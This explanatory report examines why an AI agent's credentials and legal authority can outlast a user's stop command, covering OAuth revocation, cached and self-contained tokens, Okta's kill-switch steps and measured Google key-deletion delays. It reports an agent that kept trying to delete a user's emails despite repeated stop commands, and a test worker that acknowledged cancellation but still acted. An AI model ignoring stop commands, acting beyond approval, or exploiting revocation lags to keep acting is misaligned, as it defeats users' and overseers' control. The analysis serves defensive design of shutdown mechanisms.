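# The delay between revoking an AI agent's credentials and ending its legal authority

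## What ends when a user tells an AI agent to stop?

An AI agent is software that plans and takes actions for someone, such as ordering goods, paying bills, booking travel or changing records in other companies' computer systems. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which writes standards for online login, distinguishes agents from simple chatbots. A chatbot produces text, while an agent acts on outside services, with a language model making the decisions as the program runs. To use these services, the agent needs credentials, which are data that prove a right of access. Its actions can also have legal consequences for the person it works for, such as a debt to a shop.

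A user tells an agent to stop by pressing a button or typing an instruction. This stop command is often called a kill switch. The user presumably wants it to end both the agent's technical access and its power to commit the user to anything, but the two can end at different times. The access ends when computer systems stop accepting the agent's credentials, which depends on how engineers built those systems. The power ends according to legal tests, most of which depend on who knew of the stop and when. The revocation lag is the time from the stop command to the last request that a service accepts on the revoked credential. It can last from seconds to hours, and money can be transferred during that time.

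### The parties

The principal is the person or company the AI agent acts for. Principals see what the agent's screen shows and can issue the stop command, but they seldom see the credentials or know how long each one lasts.

A computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, according to the commentary to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American agency law that courts often follow. The commentary, which Powell quotes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, treats a program as an instrumentality of whoever uses it. It limits the point to programs as they stand "at present", and Powell argues for changing it. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also treat AI agents as tools, because legal agency rests on consent between two parties and software cannot consent. An "AI agent" is therefore an agent only in the engineering sense. A court must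 apply agency law by analogy or look for a person or company behind the program.

The agent platform hosts or supplies the AI agent and receives the principal's instructions to it. It can usually also see the requests that the agent sends out. It can halt the processes on its own machines and discard the credentials it stores. But "the platform" often means several businesses. *AI Agents are not ready* lists the company that trained the model, the one that runs it, the developer who built the application around it, and the suppliers of tools and data. On that paper's argument, none of them alone fits the legal role of agent, and the user can neither observe nor change most of what they control. A stop button provided by one of these companies may not stop processes run by the others.

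The roles of authorization server and accepting service come from OAuth, the standard by which an application gets limited access to a user's account elsewhere. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft of the standard's next version, defines both. The authorization server issues tokens once the user has approved, and it also records revocations. The accepting service, which OAuth calls the resource server, holds the data or function that the agent wants, receives the credential with each request, and decides whether to act. The same company or two different ones may run them, and one authorization server may issue tokens for many accepting services. The draft does not cover how the two communicate, so the authorization server can have a revocation on record while the accepting service has not been notified.

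The service that accepts the agent's requests also has no access to communications between the user and the platform. Often it cannot distinguish the agent from the user. South points out that services commonly log an agent's request as if the user had made it.

The counterparty is the outsider the agent deals with, such as a merchant or supplier. It sees an order, a name, a delivery address and perhaps earlier orders, and it can refuse, fill or cancel the order. Its ordering system may be the accepting service. The bank holds the principal's money. It sees payment requests and can decline them or block a card, but it cannot observe the agent and will normally learn of the stop only if someone tells it.

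### The credentials

Before OAuth, users gave an application their password to let it reach their account. Hardt and colleagues recount that users could then cut off one application only by changing the password, which also cut off all the others. Tokens let a user withdraw access from a single application.

An access token is a string of characters that represents permission for certain kinds of access, for a period that the authorization server sets. The agent presents it to the accepting service with each request. When the access token expires, the agent can exchange a refresh token for a new one, and it sends the refresh token only to the authorization server. Revoking the refresh token therefore stops the agent from using it to get new access tokens, but the current access token may keep working until it expires, depending on how the service checks it.

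An API key is a fixed secret string that a program sends to a service to identify itself or its owner. Many API keys work until someone deletes or replaces them. A session is the logged-in state that a website maintains after a user signs in, usually using a small file in the browser. An agent that operates a browser works inside the user's session and looks to the website much like the user.

If an agent has a principal's card number, revoking the agent's tokens does not change that number, and another merchant may well accept it. Someone has to ask the bank to cancel the card.

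### Authority and notice

Authority is a legal power to bind the principal to the agent's promises. Most American discussion starts from the definitions in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006).

An agent has actual authority to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants it done. The principal need not have mentioned the specific act. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant who is given an urgent document at 3 p.m. and told to get it to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over others at $100 and $75. Nobody mentioned couriers or prices, but the choice is probably within the assistant's authority because the delivery is urgent. The test is hard to apply to software because it depends on what an agent reasonably believes, which also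 makes it hard to determine exactly when a stop command ends actual authority.

Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for a principal, and that belief comes from the principal's own words or conduct. A merchant has some basis for this belief if it has filled several orders from the same agent and the principal paid each time. According to the American Law Institute, ending actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, so an agent may keep the power to bind a principal who has already dismissed it.

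A stop command affects both kinds of authority through notice, which is broader than knowledge. The Maine Legislature's *Notice; knowledge* enacts the definition in the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute that American states have adopted for sales, payments and similar dealings. Under that definition, a person has notice of a fact if they actually know it, have received a notification of it, or have reason to know it from the circumstances they are aware of. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Knowledge and Notice*, a provision of partnership law, a person receives a notification when it comes to their attention or is duly delivered to their place of business or any other place they hold out for receiving communications. A company can therefore have notice of a message that no employee has read. Neither statute was written with AI agents in mind, but a stop button on a platform's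 own website looks much like a place held out for receiving communications.

A credential, by contrast, is a technical ability to act. A caretaker who has lost the job but kept the key can still open the door, but that does not determine whether the caretaker may go in. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the protocols that agents now use to connect to other systems. These protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

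*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for permission that becomes outdated while work is under way. A token may still be valid after the agent has finished the task or the user has changed the instructions. It may also expire halfway through a task that the user still wants done, leaving the agent with authority to continue but no access.

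### Five moments in a stop

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that when a user revokes an agent's authority, the revocation should invalidate active credentials, stop pending automated work and, where the rules call for it, lead to deletion of data. This seems right as a statement of what users are entitled to expect, but stopping an agent involves separate tasks that may fall to different companies. Deciding who owes what requires recording separate times for at least five moments.

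A stop command occurs when the principal gives the instruction. The platform may receive it later or in an unusable form, and receipt does not guarantee that the agent halts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* concerns Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta AI, who had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to ask for approval before acting. By her account, the agent lost that instruction when the software condensed its working memory, and it kept trying to delete her emails despite her repeated commands to stop. She wrote in a post, reproduced by Willison (2026), that she could not stop it from her phone and had to rush to the computer where it was running.

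The bank and the counterparty each receive notice separately, and either may never receive it. A user's message to the platform does not, on its face, notify a shop.

The revocation lag ends with the last request accepted on the credential, which may come before or after the bank's notice. The platform's acknowledgement does not establish when that request was accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes signals that an operator might take as proof of a completed stop. A service that acknowledges a cancellation has accepted or attempted a change in a task's status, but the underlying work may continue. A process that exits may have handed jobs to other programs. After a token is revoked, a second credential derived from it may remain valid.

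A task's last effect in the world can come even later. Zhu and Wang describe a task that queues a message and makes a reservation with an outside provider before anyone orders a stop. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the local process exit, but a remote machine can still pick up the message and finalize the reservation. An ordinary purchase can also continue after a stop. In Desai and Riedl's account of a one-click purchase, the merchant's system calls a payment company to check the buyer's credentials and funds, money moves between accounts, and a parcel goes from a warehouse shelf to a truck. Once the merchant has accepted the order, the truck can leave whether or not the agent's token still works.

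### The example of Dana

Dana is a consumer whose AI agent shops for her. The agent holds a refresh token, a one-hour access token that lets it place orders, and her debit card details.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:40 | The authorization server issues the access token, which will last one hour. |
| 14:00 | Dana presses stop. The authorization server revokes the refresh token at once. The access token still works. |
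| 14:12 | The agent orders goods for $600 from a merchant it has used before, and pays with Dana's debit card details. |
| 14:15 | Dana telephones her bank. |
| 14:25 | The agent places and pays for a $250 order. |
| 14:40 | The access token expires. |

The stop command and its receipt by the platform both fall at 14:00 or within moments of it, since the refresh token was revoked immediately afterward. The bank has notice at 14:15 at the earliest, and how much notice depends on what Dana says in the call. No merchant receives notice on these facts. The last accepted request comes at 14:25, which makes the revocation lag 25 minutes, though the token would have allowed 40. The last effect is not on the timeline. It may be a delivery two days later, though Dana might still cancel before then.

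All $850 of spending came after Dana had told the agent to stop. The $600 order came three minutes before her call to the bank, and the $250 order came ten minutes after it. Dana may owe for both orders, one or neither. Her position against the bank may differ from her position against a merchant, because she contacted the bank that afternoon but did not contact any merchant.

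## Why do tokens, keys and sessions keep working after they are revoked?

Revoking a credential changes a record, usually in the issuing company's database. The credential is a string of characters, and the agent still has its copy. That copy stops working only when the service that receives it refuses it. In Dana's case, the authorization server recorded the revocation of the refresh token at 14:00. The service that took the $600 order at 14:12 still accepted the access token because it checked tokens without consulting that record.

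### How an agent gets its tokens

Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, illustrates the standard with a user who wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site. With an AI agent, the agent platform takes the place of the printing service, which OAuth calls the client. The usual sequence has six steps:

1. The platform sends the user's browser to the authorization server, with a description of the access it wants.
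2. The user signs in there and approves. The authorization server sends her browser back to the platform with an authorization code, a short-lived string that works once.
3. The platform sends the code directly to the authorization server, usually with proof of its own identity. The server returns an access token and, if its operator so chooses, a refresh token.
4. The agent attaches the access token to each request it makes to the accepting service.
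5. The accepting service checks the token and, if the token passes, carries out the request.
6. After the access token expires, the platform sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token.

The user takes part only in the first two steps. The platform can then repeat the last three for as long as the refresh token lasts, even when she is away from her computer.

Hardt leaves the check in step 5 outside the standard, so each operator decides how to check tokens. That decision largely determines how long a revoked token keeps working. Hardt mentions two designs, one in which the token identifies a stored record of the permission and one in which it contains the permission itself, with a signature to verify it.

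### What a revocation request does

A year later, Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009), added a standard message for revoking tokens. They had in mind a cooperative application that reports it no longer needs its tokens when a user logs out, changes identity or uninstalls it. They state that the standard is not, in general, a countermeasure against token theft or abuse. Stopping an AI agent is harder because the program that should lose access may still be running and sending requests.

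The application also has to send the message itself. The authorization server first authenticates the sender, then checks that it issued the token to that sender, and refuses the request if it did not. A merchant or bank that suspects an agent has gone wrong therefore cannot revoke the agent's token this way. The user can sometimes remove the agent's access without going through the platform, because many services have a page that lists the applications connected to an account and lets the user remove one.

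Once the checks pass, the server invalidates the token. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe the invalidation as immediate but allow for a "propagation delay" during which some servers have the information and others do not. They ask operators to keep that period short and forbid the application to use the token after it receives a success reply. The prohibition binds the application, which is what the user is trying to stop with a stop command. If one of the platform's machines keeps sending requests because the stop has not reached it, the prohibition does not make the service that accepts the token refuse them.

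Under the standard, every implementation must support revoking refresh tokens and "should" support revoking access tokens, a term that allows exceptions in internet standards. If the platform revokes a refresh token and the server supports revoking access tokens, the server should also invalidate every access token that came from the same approval. If the platform revokes an access token, the server may revoke the refresh token too, but does not have to. The platform could then use a refresh token that is still valid to get a new access token at once, so revoking an access token alone may achieve almost nothing.

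Dana's refresh token was the right one to revoke. Her access token kept working either because the authorization server does not support revoking access tokens or because the service that accepts the token never checks with that server.

The server returns the code 200, the web's ordinary signal of success, whether it has just revoked the token or the token was already invalid. Lodderstedt and colleagues reason that the application could do nothing useful with an error, and that the aim was an unusable token anyway. That is sensible for a logout, but it makes the reply weak evidence that an agent has lost access. Hardt describes a practice called refresh token rotation, in which the server replaces the refresh token each time the application uses it and invalidates the old one. If a platform has mistakenly stored an old refresh token and submits it for revocation, it can receive a 200 while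 the current refresh token still works, unless the server's policy is to cancel the whole family of tokens.

In *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works*, Lane (2026) draws on an essay by Michał Piszczek to reach the same conclusion, that a 200 response shows that the server processed the request without an error but does not prove that anything stopped. Other failures are easier to detect. A server that cannot revoke access tokens returns a specific error, and one that is temporarily unavailable returns a 503. After a 503, the application must assume that the token still exists and may try again later.

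### Looking a token up, or reading it

Some services store every access token in a database and look it up on each request. *Revoking Access*, a guide for developers who run OAuth services, explains that the operator can then revoke access simply by deleting the user's tokens, which makes the next request fail. The revocation lag lasts only until the service finishes any request it accepted just before the deletion.

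With a self-contained token, the authorization server writes the permission into the token itself, typically with the user's identity, the service the token is for and an expiry time, and then signs it. The most common format is the JSON Web Token (JWT), which stores the expiry time in a field called "exp". When a request comes in, the accepting service verifies the signature with a key it already holds, confirms that the token is meant for it, and compares the expiry time with its own clock. The service needs only the token, the key and the clock for these checks. Revoking the token changes none of these, so it keeps working until it expires.

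Dana's two orders show the effect, if her token was self-contained. The authorization server issued it at 13:40 with an expiry time of 14:40. At 14:12 and again at 14:25 the signature was genuine and the clock showed a time before 14:40, so the service accepted both requests. At 14:41 it would have refused a third, though nobody had told it about the stop. Had the service looked the token up in a current record, and had the authorization server cancelled the access token along with the refresh token, it would have refused both orders. (The agent would still have had her card number to try elsewhere.)

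As Lane points out, nobody can un-sign data that is already in circulation. A signature shows that the issuer once made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the issuer still wants others to rely on it. To revoke a self-contained token before it expires, someone has to get newer information to wherever the service decides whether to accept it.

Engineers often choose self-contained tokens knowing that they can keep working after they are revoked. A service can verify these tokens without querying the authorization server on every request, so it can keep running if that server goes down. Lodderstedt and colleagues say the choice depends on the system's design and the provider's risk analysis. According to *Revoking Access*, if the check uses no outside information, the operator can only block the application from getting new tokens and wait for the old ones to expire.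 Access tokens from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service for organizations, expire after one hour by default. Operators can shorten the wait with briefer token lifetimes, shared lists of revoked tokens or pushed signals, but each has drawbacks.

### Cached answers and copied keys

Looking up a token's status does not guarantee a current answer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard query for this lookup. The service accepting the token sends it to the authorization server, which replies that the token is active or inactive and may add details such as its expiry time. If tokens can be revoked, the server must check for revocation before it replies.

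But querying for every request takes time and adds network traffic. Richer therefore lets the accepting service cache the reply and reuse it for later requests. If the user revokes the token in the meantime, the service continues to rely on the old reply, and Richer states that the revoked token could work during this period. The only fixed limit is that a service must not keep the reply beyond the token's expiry time, if the reply contains one. The token in Richer's sample reply has a life of 6,000 seconds, so a service that cached the reply for as long as the rule allows could accept a revoked token for up to 100 minutes, which is no better than a self-contained token with the same lifetime. Most operators would presumably choose a much shorter period, and Richer notes that highly sensitive systems can turn caching off.

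A deleted API key with no expiry time keeps working until the deletion reaches the machines that check it. A large cloud provider runs those machines in many locations, each with its own copy of the account records. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM*, a help page for Amazon's access-management system, says that the system uses "eventual consistency", which means that the copies will agree in the end but a change made in one place may not be visible in another straight away. Its examples are changes to users, groups, roles and policies, not deleted keys, but a deletion is also a change to the account records and presumably spreads in the same way.

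While the change is spreading, the result of a request depends on which copy a machine checks. The same key can fail in one location and succeed in another a moment later, so one refused request doesn't prove that the key has stopped working everywhere. AWS advises customers to verify that a change has spread before their live systems depend on it. This advice seems mainly aimed at people who have just granted a permission, but it matters more for people who have just withdrawn one, because a delayed withdrawal doesn't produce the error message that a delayed grant does.

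### Sessions that outlive the sign-in

According to Microsoft, most browser-based applications use session cookies, small files that keep a user signed in, instead of access and refresh tokens. Commonly, the user signs in through an identity provider such as Entra ID, and the application checks the resulting token once, then creates its own cookie. That cookie then gives the user access, and revoking the token does not affect it unless the application checks back with the identity provider or receives a message from it.

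Identity providers have tools that revoke many credentials at once. One Microsoft command resets a single date on a user's account, which invalidates all the refresh tokens that applications hold for the user and the session cookies in the user's browser. Nobody has to find the individual credentials. But the command does not cancel access tokens that have already been issued, and an application that never compares its own cookie with that date will keep accepting the cookie. The command is meant for events such as a stolen device, and using it to stop an agent also forces the user to sign in again to every application. If an agent works in the user's own browser session, ending that session signs out the user as well.

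Open connections can also keep working after a revocation, because a service may check the credential only when the connection opens. Lane gives the example of a WebSocket, a two-way connection between a program and a server, that keeps carrying commands after the revocation is recorded. Microsoft acknowledges, in an older copy of its guidance on revoking user access, that access can continue for some time after a revocation begins.

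### Okta's stop procedure for AI agents

Okta sells identity systems to companies, and its servers issue the tokens that many corporate AI agents use. A support article from Okta describes what it calls the kill switch for these agents. An administrator has to disable three components by hand:

1. the AI agent's record
2. the application linked to it
3. the authorization server associated with it.

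After all three steps, the agent cannot get new tokens, but the tokens it already has remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them. Revoking them is a separate fourth step, and an administrator who stops after the third may reasonably believe that the agent has no access left.

The order and timing of the steps also matter, because an agent that obtains a new token before the last component is off can use it for the token's full lifetime. With one-hour tokens, a procedure that runs from 14:00 to 14:05 could leave access until shortly after 15:00. Okta's minimum access token lifetime is five minutes, so even a company with the strictest settings has to wait if it relies on expiry. The third step may also prevent other applications from getting new tokens if they use the same authorization server.

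Okta's procedure does not start automatically, even when an agent violates policy or behaves oddly. Okta tells customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for their staff. Automatic triggers are on its product roadmap.

Okta's Agent Gateway is an important exception. It sits between an agent and the tools it uses, so it can refuse a request that the tool itself would have accepted. According to Okta's page about agent status, deactivating an agent leaves its credentials unchanged but blocks requests with unexpired tokens if the agent's traffic runs through the gateway. When Okta (2026) announced the gateway in July, it was available on request as a research release. Okta described it there as blocking "new connections", so it may not cut off connections that are already open.

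Okta's sales material is harder to interpret. A product datasheet describes an "instant kill switch" that prevents new token requests and future authorizations, which agrees with the support article if "new" and "future" are read strictly. In another announcement, Okta says its Universal Logout for AI Agents can instantly revoke all access tokens and end the agent's access across the enterprise. This feature may perform the explicit revocation that the support article leaves to administrators, but a service that verifies self-contained tokens by itself would still need to be notified. The support article seems the safer guide to when an agent's access ended, because it gives the limits as well as the function.

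Other suppliers' controls for shutting off an agent also mainly stop new tokens from being issued, although the user wants to stop the agent from using any token. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes disabling an agent identity as a way to prevent it from receiving tokens and authenticating, and the broader policies on the same page block the issuing of tokens. Neither description covers tokens the agent already has. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, the documentation for a software toolkit, calls the toolkit's revoke function a permanent kill switch, but its table of statuses lists a revoked agent's existing tokens as valid until they expire.

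### Credentials made from other credentials

A main agent often divides its work among sub-agents. It may give a price comparison to one and a booking to another, and each needs its own access. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way to provide it. A program sends an existing token to the authorization server and receives a new one, perhaps with fewer permissions or for a different service.

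A token obtained by exchanging another may keep working after the original is revoked. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no "tight linkage" between the original token and the new one. They accept that it may be desirable to pass a revocation on to the new token, but they leave this to the particular product. Thales' *OAuth Token Exchange* documents a product in which revoking the original does not affect the exchanged token, at least for tokens that an application obtains in its own name, though the exchanged token cannot outlast the original's expiry time. If Dana's agent had made such an exchange at 13:50, the sub-agent's token could have worked until 14:40, even if the authorization server and every accepting service had treated the original as invalid from 14:00.

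Derived tokens may also be difficult to find. Under the standard, a service that accepts the agent's token can itself exchange it for another token and use that to call a second service. The platform never holds this new token, so it cannot submit it for revocation, and the authorization server would refuse the request anyway because it issued the token to the first service. Jones and colleagues also permit the server to issue a refresh token in an exchange. They do not expect this to be usual, but they allow it so that a program that needs access can keep it after the original credential is no longer valid, for instance when the user is not present.

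It can also be hard to tell agents apart. Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation, where the new token can name both the user and the program acting for the user, from impersonation, where the program is indistinguishable from the user. A service that receives an impersonation token cannot pick out the sub-agent's requests, so it can only block all of the user's requests or none of them.

An agent can leave behind more than tokens. Lane lists a new API key, a scheduled data export, an additional administrator account and a presigned URL, which is a web address that gives anyone who has it access to a file. Lane asks whether "revoke this agent" should cover one token, one run of the agent, all its sub-agents, every running job, or everything the run created. A platform has to choose, and users are unlikely to guess which one it chose.

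### Work that a service has already accepted

Sometimes an action can still take effect after revocation because it no longer depends on a credential. In Zhu and Wang's example of the queued message and the reservation, more can happen even though the service has acknowledged the cancellation, the process has ended and the authorization server treats the token as revoked. The queue had already accepted the message, and the remote machine may not check the token again.

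Zhu and Wang add that the risk depends on how far the task has progressed. An operator can often discard a task that is only proposed. Once a service has accepted the task, a queue entry for it may survive a restart. A task in progress may have passed credentials to others, and a task near its end may finish before the cancellation takes effect. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe further cases. A sub-agent can continue after the main agent has changed its plan. If a confirmation is lost, the agent may retry an operation that already succeeded and so perform it twice.

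Deleting everything that descends from a revoked permission can destroy work that is still authorized. In the second half of Zhu and Wang's example, a remote worker acts under permission A, which the operator is ending, and also under permission B, which is independent and still valid. Deleting the worker would destroy the valid work under B, but leaving it alone could let A's unfinished work continue as if B authorized it. Zhu and Wang therefore record which sets of permissions are sufficient for each piece of work. If the sets are {A} and {B}, either permission is enough, and the work may continue after A ends, but only once a fresh check has explicitly moved it to B. If the only set is {A, B}, the work needs both permissions and must lose its authorization when A ends.

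They call the state an operator should aim for "root-scoped authorization quiescence". A root is an original grant of permission, such as Dana's approval of her shopping agent. The state is reached when no service can still accept an action that relies on the ended grant, and each relevant action that a service accepted before its own cut-off has a record. Reaching it does not require every machine to be idle, and it does not undo actions already accepted.

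For revoked credentials to stop working, the issuer must stop creating new permission under the grant, and each service that could carry out an action must block requests that rely on that grant. Zhu and Wang tested the difference between these two changes on a local system with harmless dummy actions. In the main comparison, a worker program had an action scheduled before any attempt to stop it. The program then acknowledged a cancellation but submitted the action anyway.

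| What the test did to stop the action | Runs | Response of the receiving service |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and received an acknowledgement | 2 | Accepted the action |
| Also ended the grant at the issuer, with no barrier at the service | 1 | Accepted the action |
| Ended the grant and put up the barrier | 2 | Refused the action |
| Same, followed by a restart of the system | 1 | Refused the action |
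| Same, with a program that had loaded the records before the stop | 1 | Refused the action |

The action, its timing and the acknowledgement were the same in the first three rows, so the difference in outcome came from the barrier at the receiving service. The test consisted of seven runs on a purpose-built system and contacted no outside provider, so it cannot show how often real services behave this way. The second row is close to Dana's situation, in which the authorization server had stopped issuing tokens but the accepting service had changed nothing.

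Checking each service separately is also not enough, because a message can be travelling between two services when the first has nothing left to send and the second has nothing waiting. Zhu and Wang therefore require the operator to match every message sent with a record of its acceptance, refusal or expiry.

They also prove that if a service provides neither a complete list of pending work nor a reliable way to refuse it, evidence from the other services, however much there is, cannot always settle whether the ended grant will still have some effect. Their system then returns "indeterminate" and does not change that to a success after a period of silence. A shop that offers only an order form and a confirmation email would be such a service. If Dana's agent had left an order waiting there, neither she nor the platform could tell from the revoked token whether the shop would still process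 it.

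## How long does the lag last, and how much can an agent do in it?

Known lags range from a few seconds to about an hour, depending mostly on the kind of credential. The most detailed public measurements are for Google API keys, which programs use to call services such as Google Maps and the Gemini AI models.

### Deleted Google API keys

In May 2026 Aikido Security, which sells security-testing software, published a test of how long these keys work after their owner deletes them. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) reports ten trials over two days. In each trial, Leon's team created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until several minutes had passed without a valid response. They measured the time from the deletion to the last successful request.

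The shortest time was nearly 8 minutes, the longest nearly 23, and the median about 16. These figures exclude any time a platform takes to delete the key after a stop command.

The keys also failed unevenly, because a deletion reaches some of Google's servers before others. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. Even 5% is little protection against a program that retries. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, one success would take 20 attempts on average, or about five seconds at four requests a second. (The attempts may not be independent, since several requests in a row may go to the same server.)

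Leon's team sent the first set of requests from a home internet connection on the East Coast of the United States. They then ran five more trials with rented machines in three Google regions, deleting one key per trial and sending requests from all three machines at once. In the first of these trials, 82% of requests from the eastern United States succeeded in the first minute, compared with 60% from western Europe and 32% from Southeast Asia. Over the whole period, the median success rate was 22% from Asia and about 49% from each of the other two regions. Leon, working from outside Google, cannot explain the difference, and a request from a machine in Singapore does not necessarily go to a server in Singapore.

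Ten trials are enough to show that the delay exists and can exceed 20 minutes, but not to establish its maximum. Leon says a higher request rate might have recorded longer delays. Near the end, when perhaps one request in several hundred still succeeds, a program that sends four a second can easily miss the last server that would have accepted the key. The team repeated some checks a few weeks later, which makes a temporary network fault an unlikely explanation. They saw the same behavior with keys for Google Maps and BigQuery, a data-analysis service.

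Leon advises owners to assume that deleting a key takes 30 minutes and to watch the key's traffic during that time. Google's console can show successful requests by credential, but it groups refused requests from all deleted keys under the label "UNKNOWN", so an owner who has deleted several keys may not be able to tell which one somebody is still trying to use.

The delay also weakens the common precaution of creating a fresh key for each task and deleting it afterwards. If each key kept working for 23 minutes after deletion, a platform that deleted one every five minutes would have four or five deleted keys still working at any moment.

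### Google's response

Google first closed Leon's report as "won't fix". Leon understood this to mean that Google considered the delay a known property of the system, not a security issue. PPC Land (2026) gives 21 May as the publication date. According to an update from Leon, Google reopened the report the next day and classed it as P0, the top priority for a bug.

Google does not appear to have announced a fix by early December 2026, but it has changed the keys for Gemini, which helps some owners. Anyone who creates a Gemini key in AI Studio, Google's website for developers, now gets an "authorization key". Each of these keys carries the identity of a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. These are apparently the newer keys that Leon also tested, which stopped working about one minute after deletion. Google says it can quickly block authorization keys that its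 systems detect as leaked, but an owner deleting a key is a different event.

Many older keys still work. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that Gemini began refusing unrestricted standard keys on 19 June, and that Google planned to refuse all standard keys by September. Google may not have carried out the second step. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, records that Google removed the notice about the September deadline on 26 September. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?*, a guide last updated on 29 November, mentions only the refusal of unrestricted keys. An agent may therefore still hold a working standard key that its owner has restricted to Gemini. The plan never covered standard keys for Maps.

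According to Google Cloud's *Manage API keys*, an owner can also restore a deleted key within 30 days, and the restoration may take a few minutes to spread. Leon found no similar warning that deletion may be delayed. Instead, according to the dialog box for deleting a key, the key can no longer be used, and this wording may matter to Google's liability.

### Faster keys and slower tokens

Two other kinds of key stop working within seconds. Leon's team measured a delay of about five seconds for Google's service account keys, though Leon does not say how many trials they ran. Leon also cites researcher Eduard Agavriloae's report of a delay of about four seconds for deleted AWS access keys. AWS's help page gives no figure.

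Leon argues that Google could fix the delay for its standard keys because revocation already takes effect faster for some of its other credentials. Scale does not seem to be an obstacle, since all these credentials work across the same worldwide network. But the comparison does not show how much work the change would take, because Google may check different types of credentials through different systems.

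With a self-contained token, the lag is the time left before the token expires when the user presses stop. If an agent gets a new token whenever the old one expires, and the user is equally likely to press stop at any moment, the average lag is half the token's lifetime and the longest is all of it. With Microsoft's default of one hour, the lag is 30 minutes on average and 60 at most. With Okta's minimum of five minutes, the average is two and a half minutes. Dana's 40 minutes was somewhat longer than the average for a one-hour token.

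### Multiplying the rate by the lag

The number of acts an agent can complete after a stop is roughly its rate of action times the lag:

acts = rate × lag

The table applies this to two invented agents. One places an order every ten minutes, close to the pace of Dana's agent. The other is a software agent that sends ten requests a second. The table uses the lags given above, with the longest possible wait for tokens.

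| Credential | Lag | Orders by the shopping agent | Requests by the software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS access key | 4 seconds | under 0.01 | 40 |
| Google service account key | 5 seconds | under 0.01 | 50 |
| Newer Gemini key | 1 minute | 0.1 | 600 |
| Token with Okta's minimum lifetime | 5 minutes | 0.5 | 3,000 |
| Standard Google key, median | 16 minutes | 1.6 | 9,600 |
| Standard Google key, longest | 23 minutes | 2.3 | 13,800 |
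| Token with Microsoft's default lifetime | 60 minutes | 6 | 36,000 |

The fractions are averages. With a lag of one minute, the shopping agent would complete an order after about one in ten stops, and with a lag of a few seconds it almost never would. Cutting the lag from 16 minutes to one removes most of the problem for an agent this slow, but the software agent still sends 600 requests in that minute.

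If the service accepts only some of the requests, the number of completed acts is the number of requests multiplied by the share that succeed. At the 49% success rate that Leon's team saw from the United States and Europe, the software agent's 9,600 requests would produce about 4,700 completed acts. Refusals would reduce the shopping agent's total much less, because it has ten minutes to retry each order.

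An agent's request rate is harder to estimate than the lag. A language model may need several seconds to choose each step, which keeps many agents well below ten requests a second. But an agent can write a short program that sends requests far faster than the model could choose them, and several sub-agents can act at once. A user who has watched an agent work slowly on screen may underestimate what it could do in 16 minutes.

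The harm also depends on what each request does. Thousands of requests to read a public price list may harm nobody, but a single request can delete a database. Leon warns that someone with a deleted Gemini key could still download files the owner had uploaded, and the owner cannot recall those files after the key stops working.

### From acts to money

Multiplying the number of acts by their average cost gives an estimate of the loss. Dana's two orders averaged $425. At one order every ten minutes, her agent could have placed four in the token's remaining 40 minutes, for a total of $1,700, twice what it spent.

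A spending cap limits that sum to whatever remains under the cap at the time of the stop. Suppose Dana's bank limited the card to $500 a day and she had bought nothing else. The bank would have declined the $600 order at 14:12 and allowed the $250 order at 14:25, so the spending after the stop would have been $250. With a cap of $700, the bank would have allowed the $600 order and declined the $250 order. With a cap of $1,000, it would have allowed both.

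Reports of stolen keys give some idea of how fast a software agent can spend. These cases involve thieves, not agents that kept working after a stop, but the service charges for use in the same way. Truffle Security describes a developer who faced $82,000 in charges within 48 hours after a Gemini key was stolen. KPMG identifies the victim as a three-person team in Mexico whose usual bill was $180 a month.

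That is about $1,700 an hour, or $28 a minute, if the charges built up evenly. At that rate, the median delay for a standard Google key would cost about $455, and the longest, 23 minutes, would cost about $655. These sums are large next to a monthly bill of $180, but even the longest delay is less than 1% of 48 hours. In a case like this one, most of the charges build up before anyone notices the problem, so faster deletion would save only a small part of the money.

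Organized misuse can be faster. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes "transfer stations" that run on stolen AI credentials and can make tens of millions of calls a day. At ten million calls a day, a station would make about 160,000 in 23 minutes, though its operator may spread them over many keys. In some cases Unit 42 handled, charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone discovered and contained the theft.

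Providers' own caps may be too high to limit spending during the lag. According to Bitdefender, another security company, the spending caps for higher tiers of Gemini customers can run from $20,000 to $100,000 or more. At $28 a minute, a program would take nearly 12 hours to reach even $20,000. Bitdefender adds that Google has introduced caps for individual projects, which an owner could presumably set much lower. A low cap would work within minutes only if the provider counted the charges that quickly. Truffle Security heard from developers who had no warning of large bills until the charges arrived, and a cap that relied on equally late figures would also take effect late.

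### A simulated comparison

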